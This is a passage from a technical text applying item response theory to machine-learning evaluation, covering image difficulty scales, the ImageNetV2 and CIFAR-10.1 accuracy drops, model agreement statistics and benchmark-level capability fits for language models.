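The two traditions treat different things as random. Exam analysts often assume that abilities follow a normal distribution and estimate a separate difficulty for each question, since an exam has many takers and few questions. Recht and colleagues assume a distribution for image difficulty but not for model ability.

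The chance of a right answer also means something different for classifiers. For a person, de Ayala defines it as the share of right answers they would give if they met the same question an unlimited number of times, independently. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so the chance has to mean the share of equally skilled classifiers that get the image right.

### Estimating difficulty from the full table

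Recht and colleagues needed only each model's accuracy to draw a trend line. Fitting an item response model requires the whole table of each person's result on each question, but it also estimates every question's difficulty. A common method starts from a rough ability for each person, such as the logit of the share of questions they answered correctly. It then adjusts each question's difficulty until the expected number of right answers matches the actual number, re-estimates the abilities from the new difficulties, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

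de Ayala works through the difficulty step for a five-question mathematics test. Someone with one right answer out of five starts with an ability of ln(1/4), or −1.39. The easiest question, which 13,319 people answered correctly, starts with a difficulty of −0.83. Successive adjustments move it to −1.82, −2.03 and −2.04, where it settles. The standard error is

1 / √( sum over persons of p(1 − p) ),

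where p is each person's chance of a right answer. For this question it is only 0.024.

Classifier studies, by contrast, have many images and few models. With 91 models and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of an image's difficulty is at best 0.21 logits when every model has an even chance of getting the image right, and 0.35 logits when every model has a 90 percent chance. Images that all the models get right, or all get wrong, have no finite difficulty estimate. For the 66 ImageNet models discussed earlier, these make up about a third of the images. To place them on the scale, a researcher has to add weaker or stronger models or make a prior assumption about the range of difficulties.

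The full table can also give the size of the difficulty spread relative to the noise, which accuracies alone leave unknown. Pairs of those 66 models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, and their average accuracy was 75.6 percent. If every model had exactly that accuracy, the Gaussian difficulty model would produce that much agreement when the correlation between two models' sums of difficulty and noise was about 0.82. The correlation equals σ²/(σ² + 1), so the spread σ would be about 2.2.

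On that estimate, the 0.35-probit loss on ImageNetV2 corresponds to a rise in mean difficulty of about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. The calculation is rough because it ignores differences in accuracy between the models. It also counts errors that similar models share for reasons other than difficulty as evidence of difficulty, which would make σ too large.

### Tests of fit

Fitting a model gives numbers for every person and question even if its assumptions are wrong, so psychologists test the fit separately. Erling Andersen's test for the Rasch model divides people into high and low scorers and estimates the difficulties in each group. If the model holds, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from sampling error. A question that is much harder than another for weak students but no harder for strong ones would violate the model.

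Another check is for leftover correlations. Once ability and difficulty are known, a right answer on one question should not make a right answer on another more likely. Questions about the same reading passage often fail this test, because a person who misreads the passage gets them all wrong. Two photographs of the same unusual object could have the same effect on a classifier.

A poor fit can mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that there is no single scale. A chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab describes a way to tell these apart. The method still assumes that success depends only on ability minus difficulty, but it replaces the logistic function with whatever rising curve fits the data best. If the fit becomes good, only the shape was wrong. If it stays poor, some models must be better at some questions in a way that a single scale cannot capture. Because a free curve always fits at least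 as well as a fixed one, the chapter recommends comparing its fit with that of the two-parameter model, which gives each question its own slope.

The assumption of a common scale also has consequences that need no curve at all. Suppose model A does at least as well on question 2 as model B does on question 1, and B does at least as well on question 3 as model C does on question 2. Writing the skills as A, B and C and the difficulties as d₁, d₂ and d₃, this means

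A − d₂ ≥ B − d₁ and B − d₃ ≥ C − d₂.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and d₂ gives A − d₃ ≥ C − d₁. Model A must therefore do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1. If it doesn't, no choice of skills and difficulties can reproduce the results.

Testing this requires the chance of success in each cell, and a single right or wrong answer gives little information about it. People remember questions, so an examiner can't ask one person the same question a hundred times and treat the answers as independent. Researchers can get independent answers by repeating a question to a language model that samples its answers at random. Standard image classifiers give the same answer each time, so researchers have to group models of similar skill or images of similar difficulty instead.

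This is a stronger check than whether the trend line is straight, because some transform of the axes will straighten almost any smooth trend between two test sets, but a violation of the inequality above remains under any transform.

### Equating two exams

Exam boards that set a new paper every year need to know which score on the new paper represents the same ability as a given score on the old one. Finding these matching scores is called equating.

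One design gives both papers to the same people, and another gives them to different people but includes some shared questions. Suppose three shared questions have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in the first year's fit and −0.9, −0.2 and 0.5 in the second. The questions haven't changed, so the two fits must have placed zero at different points. Adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty in the second fit puts both papers on one scale. With a two-parameter model, the analyst may also have to stretch the scale.

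Recht and colleagues ran every model on both test sets, which is the same-people design, and their probit trend line is an equating function. With a uniform loss of 0.35 probits, 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet is equivalent to 68.9 percent on ImageNetV2. Someone who has tested a model only on ImageNetV2 could use the line to estimate its ImageNet accuracy.

The original validation images in the annotators' grids served a similar purpose to shared questions, but they linked the two sets by selection frequency, not by difficulty for classifiers.

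### Questions that are harder for one group

Equating works only if each question is equally hard for everyone of the same ability. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group of people than for another at equal ability. For example, a science question with difficult English vocabulary may be harder for students who are still learning English. To test for this, the analyst has to compare students of equal science ability from both groups and see whether their chances of answering correctly still differ. A lower average score among the English learners is not enough, because they might know less science.

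In the normal-ogive model, the question has a separate difficulty for each group. Students with an ability of 1 have an 84 percent chance of success if the difficulty is 0 and a 69 percent chance if it is 0.5.

The same idea applies to families of classifiers. If the images in a new test set are harder for one family than for an equally skilled one, the two families will follow different trend lines. For instance, CLIP models lose about half as many probits on ImageNetV2 as most ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the original test set.

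Both families can follow the same trend line even if some images are harder for one family than for the other, because these differences can cancel. One family might do unusually badly on sketches and the other on dark photographs, while their total scores remain equal. Only the answers to individual images can reveal this.

### Fits to machine classifiers

In 2016, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated classifiers as exam-takers and the examples in a dataset as the questions. Chen and colleagues built on this work with a model for classifiers that report a probability for each class. The model scores the probability given to the correct class, so a cautious right answer scores lower than a confident one. Abilities and difficulties run from 0 to 1. The model also allows negative discrimination, where more able classifiers do worse on an example, and they found this useful for identifying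 noisy examples. For instance, if an image has the wrong label, good classifiers give the correct answer and are marked wrong.

They also tested their model on student answers from 33 online courses, where it predicted held-out answers better than a two-parameter logistic model in every course. They attribute this to a richer set of curves. However, taking the logit of the expected score in their formula gives

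a · [logit(ability) − logit(difficulty)],

which is the two-parameter model with its ability and difficulty scales relabelled. The two models can produce exactly the same predictions, so the advantage probably came from the way they were fitted, such as the choice of starting values.

Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) apply item response theory to ImageNet most directly, in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*. They recorded which validation images each of 91 models classified correctly. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, and the researchers trained 57 of them. They included partly trained versions because using only the strongest models makes the estimates less reliable. They then fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter logistic models with variational inference, which combines the data with prior assumptions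 to approximate the range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty.

Ranking the models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.99 for the one-parameter model and 0.98 for the other two. The corresponding correlations between image difficulty and the share of models that got an image right were −0.96, −0.91 and −0.90. The one-parameter model also reproduced each model's number of correct answers with a typical error of 159, or about 0.3 percent of the 50,000 images.

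These figures show that the fitting worked, but they are weak evidence that the images share one scale. When all the models see the same images, a one-parameter logistic fit always ranks them by their number of correct answers, and it sets their abilities to match those numbers. It would do so even if the models had quite different strengths.

The experiment on small test sets is more informative. When the researchers ranked the 91 models using only the ten images with the highest discrimination, the result had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the full ranking. Ignoring ties, about 92 percent of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. The ten images had difficulties close to the models' abilities, as expected, because an image that every model gets right cannot separate them. The result may be optimistic for new models, because the researchers selected the images using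 the same 91 models. Including partly trained versions also widens the range of ability, which makes ranking easier.

Ramachandran and colleagues estimated the guessing parameter for ImageNet images covered with artificial frost at five levels of severity. For pictures of cardoons, a thistle-like plant, the median fell from 0.82 at the mildest level to 0.54 at the most severe. For pizza, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. These values are too high to come from blind guessing among 1,000 classes. More likely, even the weakest models tested could recognise most cardoons, and the data contained too little information about how still weaker models would perform.

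The study also used the fits to look for wrong labels. It compared the two-parameter model's estimate of the probability that a classifier would be right with the classifier's own confidence. For strong classifiers, images on which the two agreed had almost no label errors, and the error rate rose sharply as they diverged. The pattern was less clear for weak classifiers. Ramachandran and colleagues regard the assumption that each classifier has a single ability as weak, and in their preliminary results, models with several abilities fitted the data better.

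### When a whole benchmark is the item

Researchers often have only a model's total score on a benchmark. The formula of Ho and colleagues suits this case, because it is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark as the item. For a language model of capability C, the scores on two benchmarks satisfy

logit(score₁) = α₁(C − D₁)

logit(score₂) = α₂(C − D₂).

Eliminating C, as in the Gaussian case, gives

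logit(score₂) = (α₂/α₁) · logit(score₁) + α₂(D₁ − D₂).

This is a trend line on logit axes. The slope α has the same role as the discrimination of a whole exam. If every task in a benchmark were equally steep and task difficulties were normally distributed, α would be about 1.7/√(σ² + 1). A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty would therefore go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved over a small increase in capability.

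As with skill and difficulty, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. So is its unit, because doubling every C and D while halving every α changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it would give them 3 and 65 percent. The same difference in capability produces a much larger difference in accuracy on the harder, steeper benchmark.

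The fit uses 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores and has an overall R² of 0.86. Its typical error is about 10 percentage points, whereas every ImageNet model in Mania and Sra's comparison lies within about 1 point of the probit line. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits just as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.87, so these scores do not establish the shape of the curve. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models score near zero on them and the curve is almost flat there.

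Time horizons provide outside support for the capability scale. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare is 0.62.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a form of overfitting to test sets by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading AI companies report and from other benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, compared with progress of about 0.55 units a year among the best models. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the 0.12-unit difference is not good evidence of overfitting.

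Because this method uses benchmark totals, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions, although no answer has changed. Fitting individual questions avoids this problem, but Ho and colleagues used totals because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

### Language models question by question

Studies of individual questions have so far been most successful at finding faulty ones. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue that reporting an average score assumes the Rasch model, because only under that model does the average contain all the information about ability. The model also implies that any two questions should correlate positively across language models, and that each should correlate positively with the total score. They flagged questions that broke these rules in nine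 benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). Stanford AIMS Lab reports that, in the best case, experts confirmed 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions as invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a grader that did not accept "$7.00" as "7".

The confirmed faults suggest that many questions fail to fit a single scale because of errors in the test. But a valid question can also produce a negative correlation if it requires a different skill, so deleting every flagged question would make the models' abilities look more one-dimensional than they are.

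The chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates a shared scale with a small example of 50 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 100 questions. It sorts the models and the questions by their total number of right answers, which places most right answers towards one corner of the table, where strong models meet easy questions. Sorting by totals produces some gradient in any table, so this pattern alone does not establish that one ability is enough to explain the answers.

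Scaling trends also suggest that one ability dominates. Another 2025 study, *Item Response Scaling Laws*, found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of pre-training computation, and that this relation helps transfer ability estimates between benchmarks. When models differ mainly in scale, their skills tend to improve together, so one number summarizes them well. It may work less well for models that different companies trained for different purposes.

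In exam terms, the exceptions in Ho and colleagues' fit are differential item functioning at the level of whole benchmarks. Several of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's (2025) analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components account for most of the variation in scores. One is close to the single capability in their model, and the other separates models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. They also cite earlier work that needed only a handful of components.

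Newer tests of formal reasoning show how far two benchmarks can diverge. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 language models on 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and repairing logical proofs, and analysed the results with a two-parameter model. They contrast one proof-writing task with MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems:

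| Model | MATH 500 (%) | Proof writing (%) | MATH 500 (logit) | Proof writing (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 | 1.96 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 | 2.38 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 94 | 2.31 | 2.75 |

If a single ability determined both scores, the three models' points would lie on a line. From GPT-4.1 to DeepSeek 3.1, the logit rises by 0.4 on MATH 500 and by 0.6 on proof writing. From GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rises by 0.4 on MATH 500 and by 3.4 on proof writing. However, sampling error on 500 problems is more than a percentage point for each model, which is large compared with the gaps between the models on MATH 500, and three models are too few to establish whether a single ability explains both scores.

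The model o4-mini is a clearer case. It reportedly solved 99.5 percent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but it consistently places in the bottom half of the 24 models on the proof tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain such gaps with a distinction from psychology between fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which rests on acquired knowledge. Their tasks use abstract symbols to limit how much memorised mathematics can help. Their explanation would imply at least two abilities, although practice on problems like those in the competition could also produce the gap.

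The number of abilities needed depends on how much the mix of questions changes between tests. If every question in two tests requires coding and vision in the same proportions, the weighted sum of a model's two abilities works as a single skill, and the trend line stays exact. A test set and its near-copy come much closer to meeting this condition than a coding benchmark and a photograph-location benchmark do. A straight line between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is therefore compatible with models that have several distinct abilities, as long as the new images require them in about the same proportions as the old ones.

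## Whether images share one difficulty scale

The difficulty model assumes that each image has a single difficulty that is the same for every model. Comparing accuracies can't test this assumption, because the same trend line can arise whether models fail on the same images or on different ones. Testing it requires either a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models or an image-by-image comparison of their answers.

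### Selection frequency as a measure of difficulty

Selection frequency comes entirely from human annotators, so it offers an independent check. To measure how much it affects model accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared MatchedFrequency, the standard version of ImageNetV2, with the two easier versions, Threshold0.7 and TopImages. The last column of the table converts the changes in top-1 accuracy to probit gaps, starting from an average accuracy of 75.6 percent on the original test set.

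| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) | Top-1 probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.34 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.10 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | −0.07 |

All versions drew images from the same source and differed only in the selection rule, yet average top-1 accuracy is about 14 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest. That gap is as large as the one between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets.

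A shared difficulty scale would produce these results. Images that more people accept are easier for models, and each rise of 0.1 in average selection frequency reduces the gap by about 0.2 probits. The probit gap on each version is also nearly the same for all the networks, as shown earlier. If selection frequency had little to do with difficulty, or if each network had its own hard images, a stricter selection rule would not help all the networks by similar amounts.

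The same relation holds within each test set. On ImageNetV2, average accuracy on images with selection frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 20 points lower than on the whole set. On the original test set, it is 10 to 15 points lower. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photo filters as possible reasons an image is hard, but selection frequency does not identify the reason.

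Models do better on the original test set than on two of the three new sets, even though its average selection frequency of 0.71 is lower than that of all three, which should make its images the hardest. Even among images with similar measured frequencies, accuracy is lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, by about 20 points in the middle of the frequency range and 5 to 10 points at the ends.

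### How noisy frequencies biased the match

Engstrom and colleagues traced much of this discrepancy to the flaw described earlier, in which noisy measurements let doubtful Flickr images pass as matches for better ImageNet ones. They also give a simple formula for the size of the effect. Suppose that true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original test set and a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool. (Beta distributions cover the range from 0 to 1, and the second of these has more low values.) If n annotators judge each image, the matched set is a mixture of the two distributions, with weights

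n / (n + α + β) on the original distribution and (α + β) / (n + α + β) on the Flickr distribution.

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 29 percent of the matched set follows the distribution of the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9 percent with 40 annotators and stays above zero for any finite number.

The bias also appears in the annotations that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the average accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. In another test, they matched images using five annotators and checked the result against the rest. Estimates based on the five had overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by 2 to 3 percentage points. Differences in how the two teams recruited annotators can't explain these results, because all the annotations came from Recht and colleagues.

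To estimate how much of the drop remains without the bias, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNetV2 to give it the original set's distribution of selection frequencies. They did this in three ways:

| Method | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with frequencies from 40 new annotators | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

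The jackknife recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time, which shows how quickly the bias shrinks as annotators are added. The fitted model estimates smooth curves for the true frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency, and treats the annotators' votes as noisy measurements of the true frequencies. The first reduction, to 5.7 points, is the most secure because it needs only better measurements. The further reductions depend on assumptions about the noise, although all three methods change the result in the same direction.

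This critique strengthens the difficulty explanation, although it weakens the claim that ImageNetV2 matched the original test set. On the lowest estimate, about 70 percent of the accuracy drop comes from a property of the images that people can detect without a classifier. The average frequencies differ by only 4.5 percentage points, but this difference has a large effect because accuracy rises steeply with true frequency.

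Part of the remaining drop may also come from selection. Some annotators accept more images than others regardless of content, and the correction does not account for this noise. The original images also met both the first ImageNet annotators' criteria and the later study's criteria, while the new images met only the later study's.

### Wrong and extra labels

An image can seem hard because its label is wrong or incomplete. A good model then gives a reasonable answer that is marked wrong, so a shared difficulty scale could partly measure label quality.

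*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to images with several valid labels, which it finds are more common there than in the original test set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study in which people found multiple valid labels for 40 to 60 percent of the images in a subset of ImageNet.

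The top-5 results suggest a limit to this explanation. A model that recognises both a desk and the lamp on it can name both in five guesses, so extra labels should matter much less under top-5 scoring. Yet average top-5 accuracy still falls by 8.2 points on ImageNetV2, and the best networks lose more probits under top-5 scoring than under top-1.

Wrong labels matter most among the images that look hardest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines screens that keep images on which models fail, and applies them to ImageNetV2 using a procedure fixed in advance. Its main standard for correct labels is a separate human relabelling. The 36 held-out test models were right on 72 percent of all the images, but on only 23 percent of those that one screen kept. Among the kept images with verified labels, they were right on 45 percent.

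These figures imply that at least 49 percent of the screened images lacked a verified label, because a smaller share could not lower the average from 45 to 23 percent even if the models got every one of those images wrong. But models not used in the screening still scored 27 points lower on the verified images than on the whole set. Difficulty therefore carries over from one group of models to another even when the labels are right, although faulty labels exaggerate the hard end of the scale.

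### Difficulty for people

Images that are hard for models need not be hard for people. To test this on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues ranked the images in each test set by how many models classified them correctly. They took roughly the hardest 5 percent of each set, 500 original images and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students then labelled images from both groups in random order, without knowing which test set each came from.

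The students averaged 77.2 percent on the original images and 78.0 percent on the new ones. Four did better on the original images and five on the new ones. The researchers also looked at the CIFAR-10.1 images that every model had misclassified and found them all valid and recognisable.

Recht and colleagues call this study preliminary, and it used few new images. The 95 percent interval for a single student's accuracy on them spans at least 15 points. Averaging over nine students only partly reduces this uncertainty, because an unusually easy batch of images would raise all their scores. Still, if people had lost the same 0.48 probits as the models, their average would have fallen from 77 to about 60 percent. A drop that large would probably have been visible, though a drop of a few points might not have been.

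CIFAR-10.1 may therefore be harder than the original test set only for models trained on CIFAR-10, possibly because the new images differ from the training images in ways that people don't notice. If so, the difference is not easy to learn, since adding half of the new images to the training set barely improved accuracy on the other half.

A much larger study measured an image's difficulty for humans by how long people need to see it to recognize the object. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their homes. They showed each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. Participants then chose the object's name from a list of 50. Seven people saw each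 image at each duration, and no one saw the same image twice. After removing faulty trials, the researchers had 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images.

An image's difficulty for people can be measured by its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which at least half the participants recognise it. By this measure, ImageNet and ObjectNet are about equally hard, and both contain few hard images. By model-based measures, however, ObjectNet is significantly harder. As with CIFAR-10.1, the new test set is harder for models but not noticeably harder for people.

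Human and model difficulty still overlap. Model accuracy falls sharply on images that people need longer to recognise. Mayo and colleagues also found that three network measures together explain about half of the variation in human difficulty: how early in training a network learns an image, how deep in the network its final answer first appears, and how well that answer withstands deliberately misleading changes to the image. The true overlap may be larger, because seven people per duration give a noisy measurement. But the researchers cropped each picture around its main object, which removed clutter that may affect people and models differently.

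People can also judge which images will be hard for a network. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed participants pairs of images, one that networks always got right and one they always got wrong. Participants identified the easier image 81 percent of the time, and the least accurate participant did so 72 percent of the time. The task used only the extremes of the scale, so it gives little evidence about whether people can judge finer differences.

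The difficulty model requires only a difficulty scale that applies to the classifiers on the trend line, and that scale may depend on their training data. People need not find the same images hard. Selection frequency can predict this difficulty without measuring it completely.

### Agreement between two models

The most direct evidence for a shared scale is how often models succeed and fail on the same images. In the Gaussian difficulty model, as shown earlier, the sums of difficulty and noise for two classifiers have a correlation of

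ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1).

Agreement is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. It has a simple formula when both score 50 percent. Subtract the mean from each sum and divide by its standard deviation. Each model is then right when its own standardised sum is negative. Call the first sum X and write the second as

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is standard normal and independent of X. On a graph with axes X and Z, each image is a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. X changes sign across one line through the centre and Y across another, and the angle between these lines is arccos(ρ). The models disagree on the points in the two opposite wedges where X and Y have different signs. These wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, so

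agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Independent models with 50 percent accuracy would agree half the time, so arcsin(ρ)/π is the extra agreement due to shared difficulty. Mania and Sra put this extra agreement at about 0.25 for real ImageNet models. That makes arcsin(ρ) about π/4, which gives a correlation of 0.71 and a difficulty spread of 1.55.

That estimate is too low, because the models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* have an average accuracy of 75.6 percent, not 50. Independent models at that level would agree on 63 percent of the images, so the same excess agreement requires a stronger correlation. The earlier estimate of about 2.2 for the spread accounts for this.

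Differences in accuracy also have to be taken into account. If one model scores 70 percent and another 80, they must disagree on at least 10 percent of the images, even if they find exactly the same images hard. Mania and Sra express this as

agreement = 1 − (difference in accuracy) − 2 · (dominance probability).

The dominance probability is the chance that the weaker model is right where the stronger one is wrong, and it excludes this unavoidable disagreement. The next table shows the Gaussian model's predictions for this probability in two typical cases.

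| Spread (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Both models at 75.6% | Models at 73% and 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0 | 18.4% | 15.3% |
| 1.55 | 0.71 | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The dominance probabilities of the real pairs are all below 9 percent, and only about a quarter are above 5 percent, so a spread of 1.55 is too small. At these models' accuracies, a spread of 2.2 would put more than half of the pairs above 5 percent, while a spread just under 3 gives roughly the observed quarter. The real dominance probabilities also fall as the difference in accuracy grows, as they do from one column of the table to the next.

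With a spread of 3, the 0.35-probit drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 corresponds to a rise in mean difficulty of about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. This rise is modest, at a little over a third of the spread in difficulty among the images.

These numbers support a mostly shared order of difficulty. *When does dough become a bagel?* takes Mania and Sra's results to mean that a better model's mistakes are typically a subset of a weaker model's, which can overstate the overlap. If the better model is wrong on 20 percent of the images and the dominance probability is 5 percent, the weaker model is right on a quarter of the images the better model gets wrong.

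High agreement also doesn't show that difficulty depends only on the images. The ImageNet models learned from the same training pictures and often have related designs, and Mania and Sra leave open whether the data or the designs make them similar. If a gap in the training data makes an image hard for all of them, the Gaussian model correctly treats this as difficulty. If related models share errors that others don't make, a single scale is not enough, even if average agreement is high.

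### Images that every model gets right or wrong

Meding and colleagues examined agreement across whole groups of models. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, changing the optimiser, learning rate, data order and architecture, among other things. Average accuracy was 69 percent. All 13 networks were right on 48.2 percent of the ImageNet validation images, which Meding and colleagues call "trivial", and all were wrong on 14.3 percent, which they call "impossible". If all images were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, fewer than 1 percent would be trivial and almost none impossible.

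Meding and colleagues then repeated the test with 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, CLIP and a model that uses only small image patches. Allowing one model to differ from the rest on each image, they classed 46.0 percent of the images as trivial and 11.5 percent as impossible. They describe ImageNet difficulty as largely dichotomous, meaning that most images are either easy for every model or hard for every model.

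Images can divide into easy and hard ones even if their difficulty is normally distributed, with most images in the middle. Models disagree on an image only if its difficulty is close to their skill, where noise can change the result. If difficulty varies much more than the noise, most images are much easier or much harder than that.

The Gaussian model makes this precise. All 13 networks get an image right only if the one with the largest noise does. The largest of 13 standard normal draws has a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.56. With σ = 3, a network that scores 69 percent has a skill 1.57 above the mean difficulty. The sum of the difficulty and the largest noise has a standard deviation of √(9 + 0.32), or 3.05, so

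share that all get right ≈ Φ((1.57 − 1.67) / 3.05) ≈ 49%

share that all get wrong ≈ 1 − Φ((1.57 + 1.67) / 3.05) ≈ 14%.

Repeating the calculation for other spreads, with accuracy held at 69 percent, gives:

| Spread (σ) | All 13 right | All 13 wrong | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 2.2 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
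| Measured | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |

A wide normal distribution therefore reproduces the apparent dichotomy almost exactly. Tuning σ can guarantee a match to one of the two measured shares, but not to both. The same σ also matches a third measurement, error consistency, which is the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce, divided by the largest possible excess. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Meding and colleagues measured about 0.7 between their variants, and the Gaussian model with σ = 3 gives 0.70.

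The 66 ImageNet models discussed earlier provide another check, since they are different networks with a wider range of accuracies. With σ = 3, the Gaussian model predicts that about 6 percent of the images will be misclassified by every one of them, and 4.7 percent were. An image that is impossible for networks at 69 percent accuracy is often possible for better ones, so "impossible" describes an image's difficulty relative to a particular group of models.

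The match does not prove that difficulty is normally distributed, because a distribution with two separate peaks could produce the same shares. Wrong labels could too, if they made up enough of the hard images. Meding and colleagues simulated a dataset with many easy images and exponentially fewer harder ones, but this did not reproduce the pattern. They also report that label errors flagged by an automatic tool account for only a small part of the impossible images. Human relabelling may reveal more errors, since many of the screened ImageNetV2 images lacked a verified label.

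Models also share difficulty on datasets other than ImageNet. Meding and colleagues found similarly high error consistency between models on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and on an artificial dataset. They also cite error consistencies of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 between convolutional networks on three datasets that differ from the training data. These values matter because the linear trend needs a common difficulty scale on the shifted test set as well as on the original.

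Images that some models classify correctly and others misclassify are the hardest test for a single difficulty scale. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell, and it approached zero between many pairs of models. They conclude that models differ more than their overall agreement suggests.

Some of that fall in error consistency is unavoidable, because two models can disagree only on contested images. Two of the ResNet-18 variants disagree on about 13 percent of all images, which is 34 percent of the contested ones. Counting only contested images therefore lowers their error consistency from 0.7 to about 0.3, the value the Gaussian model predicts. Pairs of models with error consistency near zero are harder to explain, because they share almost no difficulty order on the contested images. A single scale therefore describes the wide range from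 very easy to very hard images well, but it is least reliable for the images that determine which of two similar models is better.

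## When models leave the line

The difficulty model assumes that every model has a single skill and an equally steep success curve that runs from 0 to 1, and that a new test set is harder by the same amount for all of them. If one of these assumptions fails, some models should leave the line in a direction that can be calculated. A departure supports the difficulty model if it follows from something known in advance, such as the number of classes. It provides much weaker support if the difficulty model can fit it only by adding a quantity estimated from the departure itself. Some departures cannot occur if each model has only one skill.

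### Guessing and wrong labels

A mixture of two networks can leave the line, as shown earlier, and so can one network mixed with random guessing. Miller and colleagues describe the recipe: for each image, use a trained classifier with probability p, and otherwise pick one of the C classes at random. If the trained classifier has accuracy A, the mixture has accuracy

pA + (1 − p)/C.

As p falls from 1 to 0, the accuracies on both test sets move in a straight line on raw axes towards 1/C.

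One of the VGG networks that Recht and colleagues tested in 2018 scores 93.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84.9 percent on CIFAR-10.1. If random guesses among the ten classes replaced a random half of its predictions, it would score 51.5 and 47.5 percent. The original network's accuracy falls by 0.44 probits from the first test set to the second, and the same drop from 51.5 percent would give 34 percent. The altered network is therefore 13 points above the trend, although it is much less accurate than the original on both test sets.

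The difficulty model explains this exception. The mixture's chance of success on an image is 0.05 + 0.5·Φ(s − τ), which stays between 5 and 55 percent. Because the builder knows p, they can put the classifier back on the line by subtracting 0.05 from each accuracy and dividing by 0.5. Because such constructions exist, Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to models trained in the standard way on the original data. They propose that a probit line predicts these models' new accuracy to within 1 percentage point.

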